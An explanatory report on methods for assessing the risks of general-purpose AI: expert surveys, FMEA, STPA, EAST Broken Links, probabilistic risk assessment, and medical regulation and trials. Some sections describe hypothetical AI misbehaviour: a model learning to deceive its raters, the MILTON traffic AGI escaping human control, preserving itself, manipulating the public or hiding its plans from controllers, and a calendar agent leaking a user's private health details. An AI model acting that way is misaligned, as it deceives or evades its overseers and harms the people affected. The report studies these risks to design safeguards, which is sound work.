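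The cost figure is just as hard to check. Suppose that one wrong action in a hundred causes a $50 billion blackout and the rest still cost $200 million each. The average cost rises to about $700 million, and the expected loss more than triples, because of an event that happens once in a thousand years. No operator can estimate an event this rare from its own records. It has to study how failures spread, and decide separately what worst case it will accept.

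### How 272 experts rated the sectors

When analysts lack measurements, they can ask experts. Saeri and colleagues did this in a study published in June 2026, which produced the ratings that Hung and colleagues compared with federal documents. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

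The experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each of 24 risk categories, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

Across all the risks, information (which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications), finance and national security came out as the most vulnerable sectors.

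| Sector | Risks with notably high ratings |
|---|---|
| Information | Disinformation, loss of privacy (medians of 4 to 5) |
| National security | Dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks (medians of 4 to 5) |
| Finance and insurance | Fraud, attacks on AI systems, AI system failures |
| Health care and social assistance | Loss of privacy, discrimination, overreliance and unsafe use (medians of 4) |

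Agriculture, manufacturing, hospitality and the arts mostly received 2s and 3s. Electricity and water again have no separate figures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks rather than a unique set each. This fits the invented example, in which the same error had different consequences in different sectors.

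Experts agreed more about the sectors at the top and bottom than about those in the middle. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about vulnerability as mostly factual, so better evidence could settle it, but they see disagreement about responsibility as mostly a matter of values. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are. Overreliance ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, possibly because the severity scale missed something that worries them about it.

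The experts held the developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards bodies) most responsible for dealing with the risks, with median ratings of 4 to 5 in most categories. They considered users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and gave the public only 2 to 3 for responsibility. Assigning responsibility this way makes sense for a risk such as weapons development, where a hospital or bank could do little, but it fits everyday errors less well. A developer can reduce *p*, but the deployer largely decides how often to use the model, who checks it and how much damage one mistake can do.

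Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the listed authors work there. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. There is no sign of interference in the results, and the data are public, but readers should know about the connection because the study ranks finance among the most vulnerable sectors.

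A more serious limitation is that the ratings are opinions. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues say these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Agreement after three rounds does not prove accuracy either, because the participants had seen each other's answers.

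The sector ratings are even less like frequencies. A 4 does not mean twice as much expected harm as a 2, and it can't replace any of the numbers in the formula. An expert who gives healthcare a 4 for overreliance has not estimated how many wrong doses get past a nurse, and someone would have to count them to find out.

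## Hazard analysis methods and what they have found

Analysts can apply the formula for expected harm only to hazards they have already identified, such as a wrong dose getting past a nurse. Engineers have had formal methods for identifying hazards since the 1950s. Three of them matter most for general AI. Analysts go through a system's parts in failure mode and effects analysis, its decisions in STPA, and its flows of information in EAST Broken Links.

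### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analysts start from a list of a system's parts or steps. For each one they write down how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next and what could prevent it. In a common version they also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it happens and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a priority. Part of the clinic's table might look like this, with invented scores:

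| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine list | A new blood thinner is missing | Draft wrongly approves ibuprofen | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| Language model | Invents a dose | Patient takes too much | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Connection to the model | Outage | Nurses write the replies themselves | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |

The clinic would start with the medicine list. But a priority of 288 does not mean 24 times as much risk as a priority of 12, because the scores are only ranks. Multiplying ranks can also put failures in the wrong order. For example, a deadly failure that is rare and easy to spot (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) gets a lower priority than a nuisance that scores 4 on all three scales (4 × 4 × 4 = 64).

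Researchers have begun to adapt FMEA to AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version that covers data, models and tools as well as human and organisational problems, such as automation bias and unclear rules about whom to alert. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which the "part" is the training meant to align an AI with human wishes, and the failure is that the AI learns to deceive the people who rate it. The paper lists the severity as catastrophic, detection as extremely unlikely, and the frequency as "low but non-zero". That frequency would fit almost any disaster, so it can't help anyone decide how much to spend on prevention.

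FMEA's main weakness is that it treats failures one at a time. When the clinic's chatbot offers an appointment to a patient with chest pain, no part has failed, yet the patient may be having a heart attack. Experienced analysts might think of this anyway, but a table of part failures would not lead them to it.

### STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises the idea behind it as follows. In complex systems with a lot of software, most accidents begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part.

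1. The analysts list unacceptable losses, such as an injured patient, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an urgent message left waiting. They turn each hazard into a constraint, for example "a nurse must see every urgent message within ten minutes".
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom. In the clinic, the manager sets rules for the nurses, and the nurses approve or correct the chatbot's drafts. Feedback runs the other way, for instance when the manager reads patients' complaints.
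3. They take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it when they shouldn't, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or go on too long.
4. They work out why each unsafe action might happen, and change the design or the rules to prevent it.

The chest pain message comes up in the third step. "Send reply" is unsafe if the nurse sends a wrong answer or sends a correct one three hours late. In the fourth step, the analysts might find that she opens messages in the order the chatbot sorted them, and that the manager, who tracks only replies per hour, never hears about the delay. The clinic could then have urgent messages bypass the chatbot.

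STPA produces a list of unsafe actions, with their causes and a rule against each, but no likelihoods. The list also depends heavily on the diagram, so analysts who leave out the receptionist will find no hazards that involve her. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive work that needs experts, which is why engineers use it mainly in fields such as aviation, where failures can kill.

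### EAST Broken Links

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) describes how people, organisations and machines share work. Researchers have used it on air traffic control, submarine control rooms and a darknet market. In 2017, Stanton and Harvey added the Broken Links procedure to turn these descriptions into risk assessments.

The analysts draw three networks. One shows the tasks and how they depend on each other. Another, the "social" network, shows the actors, which can be machines as well as people. A third shows the kinds of information they use. The analysts then combine the networks into a table that lists, for each pair of connected tasks or actors, the information that must pass between them. They delete the entries one at a time and ask what would go wrong. In the clinic, one entry would be the new prescriptions that the pharmacy sends to the chatbot. If that information is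 missing, the chatbot has no record of the blood thinner and drafts a reply that approves the ibuprofen.

This is a good way to find hazards far from the person who makes the final mistake, but it covers only information that fails to arrive. It misses errors such as a pharmacy sending another patient's prescriptions, because the link is still intact. That is a serious gap for language models, because one of their best-known faults is stating falsehoods with confidence. Analysts also learn little about an outage that cuts many links at once, because they break the links one at a time.

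### MILTON, an imagined AGI that runs the roads

The fullest published example is *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023), which is about a hypothetical AGI that manages road transport in one Australian state around 2050. The system is called MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network). The 2021 review, also led by McLean, found few articles that described what an AGI would actually do, but this study does.

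The government owns MILTON and wants it to make the roads safer, more efficient, cleaner and cheaper to run. MILTON controls driverless vehicles, electronic signs and surveillance systems, though some people still drive themselves. Technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitor it. The researchers worked out this picture in three online workshops, and six of them then spent two days drawing the networks. They arrived at

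- 5 tasks with 37 sub-tasks: running the road system, monitoring it, running the AGI, managing the AGI, and public relations;
- 33 actors, including MILTON, cyclists, police, insurers, phone apps and social media;
- 41 kinds of information, from traffic status and crash data to MILTON's plans and its "imagination", meaning its simulations of what it might do.

One researcher then broke the links and wrote down the consequences, a second reviewed the results, and the rest of the team discussed and revised them. The team found 363 risks, 141 from broken links between tasks and 222 from broken links between actors.

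| Consequence | Task risks | Social risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe roads | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Less efficient roads | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Poor public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environmental harm | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Escape from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic harm | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation by MILTON | 1 | 2 | 3 |

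(The totals add up to more than 363 because one risk can have several consequences.)

Most of the risks on the list are mundane. If MILTON doesn't pass crash data to vehicle manufacturers, they can't use the data to design safer cars. If it doesn't tell public transport companies about traffic, they plan bad routes. The public relations risks are less obvious, and McLean and colleagues note that earlier AGI research had not identified them. People who hear nothing about how well MILTON is doing may stop trusting it and have it removed.

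The networks also suggested a danger that depends on links working rather than breaking. MILTON would probably have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians, so it would have to influence them through apps, social media and the news. McLean and colleagues worry that it could use these channels to manipulate people, for example with a campaign to get human drivers off the road.

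### One broken link from start to finish

Managing the AGI is the only one of the five tasks that humans monitor. It is linked to the task of running the AGI, and the link has to carry, among other things, MILTON's objective functions, which state mathematically what it should try to achieve. One might be a formula that weighs deaths against journey times.

The analyst deletes the entry and asks what happens. The team recorded that MILTON may choose its own functions and potentially remove itself from its operators' control to achieve its own goals. They classed this as a risk of escape from human control, one of the 11 in the task network.

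Before a road authority could put this in a risk register, it would need to know how the link could break and what MILTON would do next. An update might fail to install, or a minister might change the priorities without anyone telling the technicians. Ordinary traffic software that received no new objective would keep its old settings or stop. MILTON behaves differently only because the analysts assume that an AGI might form goals of its own. McLean and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, according to which a sufficiently intelligent agent will seek things such as resources and protection from being switched off, because these help it achieve its main objectives. The thesis may well be right, but deleting an entry in a table provides no evidence for it.

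The analysis does show where a safeguard could go. The authority could require MILTON to confirm its current objectives at regular intervals, and switch the traffic lights to fixed timings whenever MILTON fails to.

The paper prints five more of the 21 control risks, and these depend less on assumptions about what an AGI would want. In these five, MILTON fails to tell its controllers about the reasons for its decisions, its behaviour, its plans, its imagined scenarios or what it is aware of. Controllers can't stop a plan they don't know about, whether it comes from a hidden goal or a mistake.

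### What the 363 risks amount to

McLean and colleagues did not rate the likelihood or severity of any of the 363 risks, so escape from human control, which makes up 6% of the list, could account for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the danger.

The length of the list mostly reflects how finely the team divided up its analysis. Each risk is one kind of information missing from one link, so a team that split "traffic status" into speed, volume and roadworks would have found more risks on the same roads. Many entries also overlap. The three published examples of efficiency risks between tasks all involve missing traffic status and end in congestion.

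One of the study's main findings, that missing information could prevent MILTON from learning or prevent improvements to the road system, has a similar problem. McLean and colleagues report that this applies to all 141 task risks and 221 of the 222 social risks. But removing information from a system that learns from it will almost always produce this result. The finding would be more useful if it showed which gaps do the most damage.

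It is also unclear how much of the social network the team tested. The paper reports 546 one-way connections among the 33 actors, but describes a network containing only exchanges between MILTON and the other actors, which could have at most 64. All the published examples of social risks involve MILTON, so the team probably broke only those links. In that case, the list leaves out anything that could go wrong between other actors, such as the police and the ambulance service. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this omission, and also left out cyberattacks.

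The same people designed the system, drew its networks, found its risks and checked the findings. They say no outside experts were available because nobody is developing an AGI to manage road transport. There were no outside experts on MILTON itself, but police officers, traffic engineers and bus companies could have judged whether the information flows around it were realistic.

Some of the results don't depend on AGI. McLean and colleagues mention that police crash reports often serve legal purposes rather than prevention, so they lack details that would help prevent crashes. A road authority staffed entirely by people already has this problem and could use much of the list as a checklist now. The parts specific to AGI are shorter and rest on weaker evidence.

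### An AGI in a combat aircraft

The same group's study of an AGI-controlled combat aircraft, *When tomorrow comes*, combines EAST Broken Links with a related method, Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes. In the second method, analysts describe a system as a hierarchy from its overall purpose down to its equipment, and ask what happens if one element fails.

The study's five groups of risk are suboptimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement (people losing abilities as they come to depend on the machine). Existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks, which is plausible because test flights and inspections exist to find faults such as a sensor that fails in fog. The study concludes that the other four groups all need new controls, although only goal alignment and superintelligence are new to safety management.

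Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) describe the two new groups more fully in an earlier paper on an aircraft of this kind, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*. An AGI might pursue its goals at the expense of other things that the system should protect, or become so intelligent that people can no longer manage it. They consider these risks more critical than poor performance. Ordinary testing would struggle to detect the first, because an AGI that hits every target by ignoring the risk to civilians would pass a test of whether the aircraft hits its targets.

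Read, Salmon and colleagues reached the same conclusion with three methods in *Summoning the demon?* (2023). The agreement adds little support, because largely the same team was studying the same imagined system. The results do show that counting risks reveals little about how critical they are, since the kinds of risk that the group considers most critical in the aircraft make up only a small part of the MILTON list.

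The group proposes controls on the developers of AGI, inside the AGI and on the wider system around it. *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence*, a page about the group's research project at the University of the Sunshine Coast, lists "common sense", morals and decision rules among the controls inside the AGI, and regulation, codes of practice and monitoring among those around it. An air force could write a monitoring procedure immediately, but it would have to decide how to test for "common sense" before ordering it from a supplier.

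### Attempts to add probabilities

A hazard list is much more useful with estimates of both likelihood and severity. In *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, five general-purpose language models listed and scored 50 risks of using AI in lung procedures. Cybersecurity and privacy risks, as a group, had the highest average impact and the lowest average likelihood, so a hospital would rank them first by impact but last by likelihood. The scores are model-generated estimates and no substitute for data, but impact and likelihood can also give opposite rankings in a list from human experts.

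Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace estimate both quantities with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They break an accident into steps, assign each step a probability, and combine the probabilities. In a fault tree, which works back from an unwanted event, an AND gate means that several things must all go wrong, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

Take the clinic again, with one draft in 200 wrong about a medicine and nurses who miss one bad draft in ten. A dangerous reply goes out if the draft is wrong AND the nurse misses it, OR if the nurse adds an error of her own, which might happen once in 10,000 replies. With probabilities this small, the two routes can simply be added:

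0.005 × 0.1 + 0.0001 = 0.0006

An event tree runs the other way, from a first event to its possible outcomes. Suppose that half the patients who get a dangerous reply follow it, and that one in 100 of those has a serious bleed. The probability per reply is then

0.0006 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000003.

At 400 replies a week, or 20,800 a year, the clinic should expect about 0.06 serious bleeds a year, or one every 16 years. The calculation also shows that a better model would not reduce the errors that nurses add.

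*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why probabilistic risk assessment is harder for general-purpose models. Power engineers can combine the known failure rates of transformers, lines and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. A model's behaviour also changes with fine-tuning and new releases, and it may fail in ways that no fault tree includes.

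These objections are weaker for everyday errors than for disasters. The clinic's calculation treats the model as a single part with one error rate, which the clinic can estimate by checking a few thousand drafts. The clinic would have to repeat the check after every update, but it doesn't need to know what happens inside the network. This kind of check can't give the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

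Wisakanto and colleagues therefore change the method in several ways. Assessors go systematically through an AI's capabilities, knowledge and possible actions, so that they don't consider only the best-known hazards. They trace how each of these could lead to harm in society. They then place the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

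A broad probability range reflects uncertainty better than a falsely precise figure, but ranges widen quickly when the assessor multiplies them. If each of three steps has a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the probability of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand. A hospital might accept the lower risk but refuse the higher one. The written assumptions may be more valuable than the estimate, since a critic can challenge them one by one.

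The framework is also designed for AI developers, evaluators and regulators, and it starts from the AI and works outwards to society. A bank could use the method, but it would have to add details of its own staff, payment limits and customers. Such details accounted for most of the difference between the three sectors compared earlier.

Researchers have made the most progress in estimating probabilities where they already had data. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites work on criminals who use AI for cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of records. Analysts have no such catalogue or records for a catastrophic loss of control over AI, which has never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that analyses of catastrophic AI risk still typically handle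 uncertainty with narrative and multiple scenarios, without explicit probabilities.

### STPA on language-model systems

In 2026 several teams applied STPA to the kind of AI that people use now. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that manages a calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. In its example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues that the treatment is the reason.

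Every tool in this example works as it should, so a list of broken tools would not include the leak. Doshi and colleagues start from the people involved and what they value. They count a leak as a loss because the user values privacy, and a late email as a loss because the user's colleagues value timely notice. From these losses they derive two requirements: emails must leave out private information unless the user allows it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone invited about any change.

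They then turn the requirements into rules that a computer can check. For instance, an email must not contain anything private from its recipient, and after each change the agent must send each invited person one email. A separate program would enforce the rules, so that safety doesn't depend on whether the agent follows them. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones and ask the user about the rest.

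Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the system, using software that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a certain length. The software quickly found leaks when the rules were missing, but none once they were added. This is much stronger than a claim that the agent usually avoids leaks, but it applies to the formal model and not yet to a working agent. It also holds only if someone has labelled the private information correctly.

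They chose an agent with a single job because they consider the scope of general-purpose agents too wide for precise safety requirements. The calendar agent may run on the same language model as a general assistant, but analysts can list most of what could go wrong because it has only one job and three tools. A clinic limits scope in much the same way when it narrows a chatbot's intended use.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool its authors built, in which a language model helps with hazard analysis. The control structure includes the on-call engineer as well as the model and the software that checks its output. The hazards they found include a report emailed while errors remain unresolved, and results wrongly attributed to different versions of the model. They wrote a safety rule for each hazard. Both of these problems are ordinary, but testing the language model alone would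 not have found either.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent inside a typical leading AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They decided against FMEA and fault trees because these focus on failures of individual parts. Using STPA, they found that a correct decision to stop the agent can come too late because of slow procedures or delayed warnings. They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to look for harm that builds up from normal variation in everyday work. This analysis suggested that safeguards can weaken even when nothing has failed. For example, a company might upgrade the agent while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one. After a similar upgrade in the clinic, nurses who have learned the old model's typical mistakes may not notice the new model's.

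This study is more cautious than the one on MILTON. Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which they say may have skewed the selection. They also report dropping two ideas, one because it proved unrealistic and the other because it was only ordinary software quality management.

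They also decline to rank the hazards or estimate their likelihood, because public documents don't contain the necessary data. They leave that to someone inside a company who can see its past incidents, how much its monitoring covers and how much work its reviewers can handle. A hospital that wanted to rank the hazards of a chatbot would need similar records: incident reports, message counts and the number of drafts each nurse checks in an hour.

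## Risk assessment of general AI in healthcare

Medicine is unusual because the law has long required something close to a sector-level assessment. A company that wants to sell software for diagnosing or treating patients has to state what the software is for and show that it is safe enough for that purpose. General-purpose AI fits this system badly because many of the models that doctors and patients consult have no official medical purpose.

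### How regulators assess medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, starting from their intended use. Software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is normally a medical device, whatever technology it runs on. The FDA puts devices in class I (low risk), II (moderate) or III (high), and the class largely determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs.

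Most AI devices so far have gone through 510(k), an FDA route for moderate-risk devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and test performance to one already legally on the market. After release, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries, and may need a new clearance before making a major change to the device.

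A program that looks for tumours in mammograms can go through all of these steps. Equivalence is much harder to show for a chatbot, since almost no older device answers open questions about any disease. The chatbot's underlying model may also change every few months.

In 2016, Congress excluded from this system some software that helps professionals make decisions, broadly programs that let the professional check the reasons for a recommendation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs qualify and confirms that the usual policies still cover devices meant for patients or caregivers. The agency also eased enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The exclusion makes sense if professionals do check the reasons, but the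 experiments on over-reliance cast some doubt on whether they do.

### When the maker claims no medical purpose

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can use a person's health records to explain test results or help them prepare for an appointment. Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) quotes its disclaimer that the product is "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". If regulators accept this disclaimer, OpenAI doesn't have to get the product classified, tested or monitored as a medical device, even if people ask it whether a lump could be cancer.

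The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that a manufacturer's claims about intended use are not enough to escape regulation. This seems right, since a regulator can also look at how a company designs and advertises a product. But the FDA's latest paper on generative AI still leaves open which functions count as devices, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

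The European Union and the UK also start from the manufacturer's stated purpose. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when a hospital uses it. If a manufacturer intends its software to inform diagnosis or treatment, the software is usually in class IIa or above, and an outside body has to assess it. It is in class III if a wrong decision could cause death. The UK's regulator, the MHRA, has taken the view that a language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims.

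A doctor could get the same answer from the same model through a regulated product or through a general chatbot on her phone, but only the regulated product would have gone through an assessment. The FDA accepts in a background paper that generative AI devices may query models that are not themselves medical devices.

Regulated medical devices that use generative AI are very new. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a July 2026 alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that UpDoc received the first FDA clearance for a device with a patient-facing language model. Two months later, the trade publication MedTech Dive still wrote that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both could be right if UpDoc had its clearance but had not begun selling.

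### The approach that the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that suggests rating each generative AI function on two scales. One is how independently the function acts. It runs from non-directive information, through information that directs an action and supervised action, to fully autonomous action, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The other is how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output, from limited to severe. One model could land in very different places (the examples here are illustrative and not the FDA's):

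| Use | How independently it acts | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what a blood thinner does | Gives information | Usually limited harm |
| Tells a patient whether ibuprofen is safe with one | Directs an action | Severe harm to a few |
| Writes an acne prescription for a physician to approve | Acts under supervision | Usually limited harm |
| Renews a heart medicine by itself | Acts autonomously | Possibly severe harm |

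Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each combination would need, or how the scales relate to the three existing classes.

Before release, the manufacturer would test the device first on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and then in a clinical setting. This sequence is loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

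The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, including any model it bought. Because the manufacturer may know little about that model, the FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily file information about their models for manufacturers to use in their applications. This would help narrow the knowledge gap between developers and deployers, but only where the developer agrees and keeps the file up to date.

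None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as for discussion only. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is convincing for the model's error rate, but much less so for the number of drafts a tired nurse has to check.

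### How often models give harmful advice

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) contrasts a medical model's score of 86.5% on exam questions with an evaluation in which physicians judged that 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions were unsafe.

Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured harmful advice in more detail, and ran new tests in 2026. They started with 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, and altered the details to protect the patients. For each case, they listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). An answer contains an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe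 only if all three physicians rated it that way.

The researchers gave the cases to 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools, which search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. As a group, the clinical tools did better than the general models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This is a problem for a clinic that relies on a nurse to check drafts, because she can correct a wrong dose more easily than she can notice a missing test.

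Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Compared with doing nothing, the worst model reduced this risk by about a third, and the best by more than nine tenths. This comparison favours the models, because these patients already had a doctor who would have done something.

The percentages also describe potential harm, since no patient received the advice. The scoring was strict, often counting an action as omitted if the answer implied it but did not state it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor who reads the answer with some judgement would probably do less harm than the figures suggest. However, every model did worse when the researchers changed details that should have made no difference, and real records contain many such details. The cases were mostly puzzling rather than urgent, so the results may not apply to a hospital ward.

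Wu and colleagues used a language model for the scoring, and it agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which different models' absolute scores barely agreed (0.04 on a similar scale). The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues' scorer only had to match each answer to a list that physicians had already rated. A hospital that wants to automate its safety tests should probably pay physicians to write such a list first.

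### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and in live use at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians made every decision, while the tool checked their notes in the background at set moments, such as after they entered a diagnosis. Green meant no concerns and yellow meant moderate concerns. A red alert, which the clinician had to acknowledge before going on, meant a possible safety problem.

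The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to half the clinicians, and independent physicians looked for errors in the records of both groups.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The last two columns together give the error rates without the tool. One diagnostic error avoided in 18.1 visits is a drop of 5.5 percentage points. If that is 16% of the original rate, the original rate was about 35%. The same calculation gives about 55% for treatment errors. With the tool, the rates were still roughly 29% for diagnosis and 48% for treatment.

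These rates are high, even though some of the errors were minor. Most care at Penda comes from clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. They see patients of every age with every kind of complaint. A clinic that makes fewer errors would gain less from the same tool but spend just as much time on false alarms.

The effect on patients' recovery is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was too small to settle the question, because a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. The Penda study would have fallen short of that even if every patient had answered the phone. Patient safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice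 actively caused harm, but they can only include cases that someone recognised.

Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result. The independent ratings reduce this concern. Language models also rated the visits, and their ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. An evaluation that relies only on other AI models may therefore overstate a tool's benefit.

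Much of the work at Penda dealt with problems that a test of GPT-4o on its own would not have revealed. Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version of the tool, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. While designing the new version, Penda tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave so many red alerts about missing history that Penda had to relax the threshold.

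### Why a model's score may not carry over

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 US physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. AI access improved the plans, but physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. Those who used the chatbot averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it and left out many of its good recommendations. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the AI's.

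The physicians in this study lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. Either error means that a hospital can't infer its doctors' performance from the model's score. Some physicians with access to AI never used it, and the gap between users and non-users was larger than the gap between the assigned groups. The larger gap is weaker evidence, though, because physicians who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

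Clinicians can also make a model's advice worse. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how models respond when a case includes a clinician's mistaken reasoning. The models diagnosed less accurately and repeated harmful next steps that the clinician had introduced. A doctor who explains her own theory before asking for a second opinion may therefore hear the same theory repeated. One remedy is to ask the model several times and keep only the steps that appear in most of the answers. This would have removed every potentially fatal step for only 10 of the 21 models.

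Assessment is also harder when the user is a patient. A test case usually contains the relevant facts, but a patient may not mention her blood thinner because she doesn't know it is relevant to her back pain. According to work cited in *No-Harm-Jury*, standard benchmarks include too few questions like those patients ask. The stakes are higher for vulnerable patients. RAPS reports that FDA advisers hesitated to recommend that children or people at risk of suicide use a hypothetical therapy chatbot without a clinician's oversight.

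### Utah's staged test of AI prescribing

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the AI draws up a treatment plan with a prescription if appropriate. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages.

| Stage | Patients | Check by physicians |
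|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | No number given | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move up a stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and no serious adverse events.

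According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The company must report a serious adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to reviewing everything. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months, forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, and specifies that the state does not endorse the product.

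This is a sector-level assessment in most respects. It also resembles the exchange the FDA asks about, in which some of the evidence comes after patients have started using the product.

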